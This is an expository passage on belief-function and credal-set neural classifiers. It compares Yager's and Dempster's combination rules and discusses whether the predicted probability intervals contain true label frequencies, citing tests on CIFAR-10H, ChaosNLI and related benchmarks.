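In *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers*, Sulc (2026) puts mass only on single classes and the frame, and treats the mass on the frame as a measure of ignorance. The network has three output layers, or heads, that use the same image features, and each head computes an amount of evidence for each class. If the total evidence is E and there are K classes, the frame gets a mass of K/(E + K), and each class gets its own evidence divided by E + K. With ten classes and 90 units of evidence, all for "cat", the masses are 0.9 on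 "cat" and 0.1 on the frame.

Sulc combines the heads by a rule that Ronald Yager proposed in 1987, which adds contradictory mass to the frame instead of discarding it. For Betty and Sally's conflicting statements, Yager's rule leaves 0.82 on the frame, compared with 1/19 under Dempster's rule. Sulc uses Yager's rule mainly because it makes training more stable. A network learns through small adjustments, whose size depends on how strongly each number affects the result. Dempster's rule divides by 1 minus the conflict, so in Sulc's test the largest effect rises from 1.33 at a conflict of 0.25 to about 5,000 at 0.9998. Under Yager's rule it is never more than 1.

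The training loss rewards belief in the correct class and slightly penalises mass on the frame. Every class then has an interval of the same width, so the class with the highest belief also has the highest plausibility and the highest betting probability. The choice of reading therefore does not affect which class the network outputs, but it can affect whether a user should trust the answer.

To test the measure of ignorance, Sulc used CIFAR-10H, which records how about 50 people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. The network was not trained on these labels. For the 10% of images that people disagreed about most, the average mass on the frame was 0.044 with Yager's rule and 0.005 with Dempster's. The two rules ranked images by disagreement about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.278 and 0.263, and their accuracy was nearly the same, at 94.3%. Dempster's rule was better at detecting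 unfamiliar images, scoring 0.912 to Yager's 0.860 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but Sulc had to impose an artificial limit on the rescaling to train that version safely.

Both rules treat the heads as separate sources. If three heads agree on a class and each leaves a mass of 0.1 on the frame, combining them leaves 0.001, even though all three use the same features. This resembles Black's example of two experimenters who rely on the same evidence. The intervals would be too narrow if we read them as bounds on frequencies. Sulc included a mechanism to discount unreliable heads but found it had almost no effect, even when one head received deliberately corrupted features.

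### Do the intervals contain the true frequencies?

If a network gives "cat" an interval from 0.6 to 0.8, the interval reading implies that the true probability of "cat" for that image is in this range. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) calls a credal set valid if it contains the true distribution over labels. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) uses the same standard and points out that testing it requires the true distribution for each input or enough samples from it. With one label per image, we can usually test only weaker properties.

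None of the results above tests validity. Detecting unfamiliar images cannot test it, because a photograph of a house number belongs to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so there is no true probability of "cat" rather than "ship" for the interval to contain. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that random-set networks assign no belief to "none of the known classes" during training, because they cannot learn it from the training examples. Sulc's correlations show that ignorance tends to rise with human disagreement, but intervals could widen as disagreement grows and still miss every true frequency.

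Manchingal and colleagues also use conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of labels and controls how often the set contains the correct one. They score labels by plausibility and choose a cut-off so that the set includes the correct label for 95% of images. The guarantee is about whether the set contains the correct label, not about that label's probability. It would hold even for a poor score, though the sets might have to be very large.

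The other published figures allow a rough check of whether the intervals contain the true probabilities. A class's betting probability always lies within its interval, so if the true probability does too, the two differ by at most the interval's width. The calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, measured over groups of images with similar confidence. If the intervals do contain the true probabilities, this error should be no larger than the average width, apart from chance variation.

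| Test images | Average interval width | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.007 | 0.048 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 0.238 | 0.142 |

On CIFAR-10, the error is about seven times the average interval width. If the error was calculated from the betting probabilities, as the accuracy was, then some of the intervals must miss the true probability. On MNIST, the difference between the two is small enough to be chance. On ImageNet, the intervals are wide enough to pass this check, but that does not prove that they contain the true probabilities.

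A more direct test is possible when many people have labelled each item. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, use CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, each with many human judgements of how the sentences relate. They measure how often a credal set contains the whole distribution of people's answers, and compare this with the average width of the intervals.

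The method starts with a classifier trained in the ordinary way. It multiplies the odds of one class by the same factor for every input, and finds how far the factor can move before the likelihood of the training data falls below a chosen fraction of its original value. If the factor can range from 1/3 to 3, a class with a predicted probability of 0.5 gets an interval from 0.25 to 0.75, and one with 0.9 gets an interval from 0.75 to 0.96. The intervals describe which probabilities remain plausible given the training data, and they need not form a belief function. As in the updating rules between envelope and Dempster conditioning, smaller fractions give wider intervals.

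On CIFAR-10, the method balanced coverage and width better than three of the five rival credal methods, and better than a fourth when coverage was high. On ChaosNLI, it matched the best rivals and let users choose almost any level of coverage, whereas each rival allowed only high or only low levels. It was slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar images than methods that train several networks, but it needed no extra training. The likelihood fraction does not guarantee any particular coverage, so users still have to measure it.

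Other methods set the size of the credal set by comparison with another model. *Distilling Calibration via Conformalized Credal Inference* (2025) uses a larger model's outputs to set the width of a smaller model's credal sets. One of the two methods in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) adjusts a single network's intervals to limit how much it understates risk relative to a reference model. In both cases, the sets may miss the true frequencies if the comparison model is wrong.

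Caprio and colleagues' other method trains several networks and forms a credal set from all the weighted averages of their predictions. It then returns the smallest group of labels whose lower probability reaches a chosen level, or abstains if the total uncertainty is too high. If a user needs a single label, the method can choose the one with the highest lower probability, which may not have the highest betting probability. For example, with masses of 0.3 on "cat", 0.1 on "dog" and 0.6 on {dog, wolf}, "cat" has the highest lower probability, 0.3, but "dog" has the highest betting probability, 0.4. Caprio and colleagues treat the claim that the credal set contains the true distribution as an additional assumption that users can test. In their experiments on MNIST, the method had competitive accuracy on clean images and needed less computation than a Bayesian alternative.

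Tests against distributions of human labels are still uncommon. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) includes one in a benchmark of many methods, and reports that earlier benchmarks had not explored such data systematically. On more standard tasks, it also tested two evidential networks, which, like Sulc's, turn amounts of evidence into uncertainty. They did worse than a single ordinary network at identifying which of their own answers to withhold, and were among the worst methods at detecting unfamiliar images.

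Even a distribution of human labels may not be the frequency that matters. If 30 of 50 people label a blurred photograph "cat", 0.6 is the frequency with which people choose that label. The animal either is or is not a cat, and the share of similar photographs that show cats could be quite different. For sentence pairs, where the question is often how readers understand the text, people's answers are closer to what we want to know. A builder who reports an interval as a bound on a probability therefore has to specify which frequency it bounds before anyone can test it.
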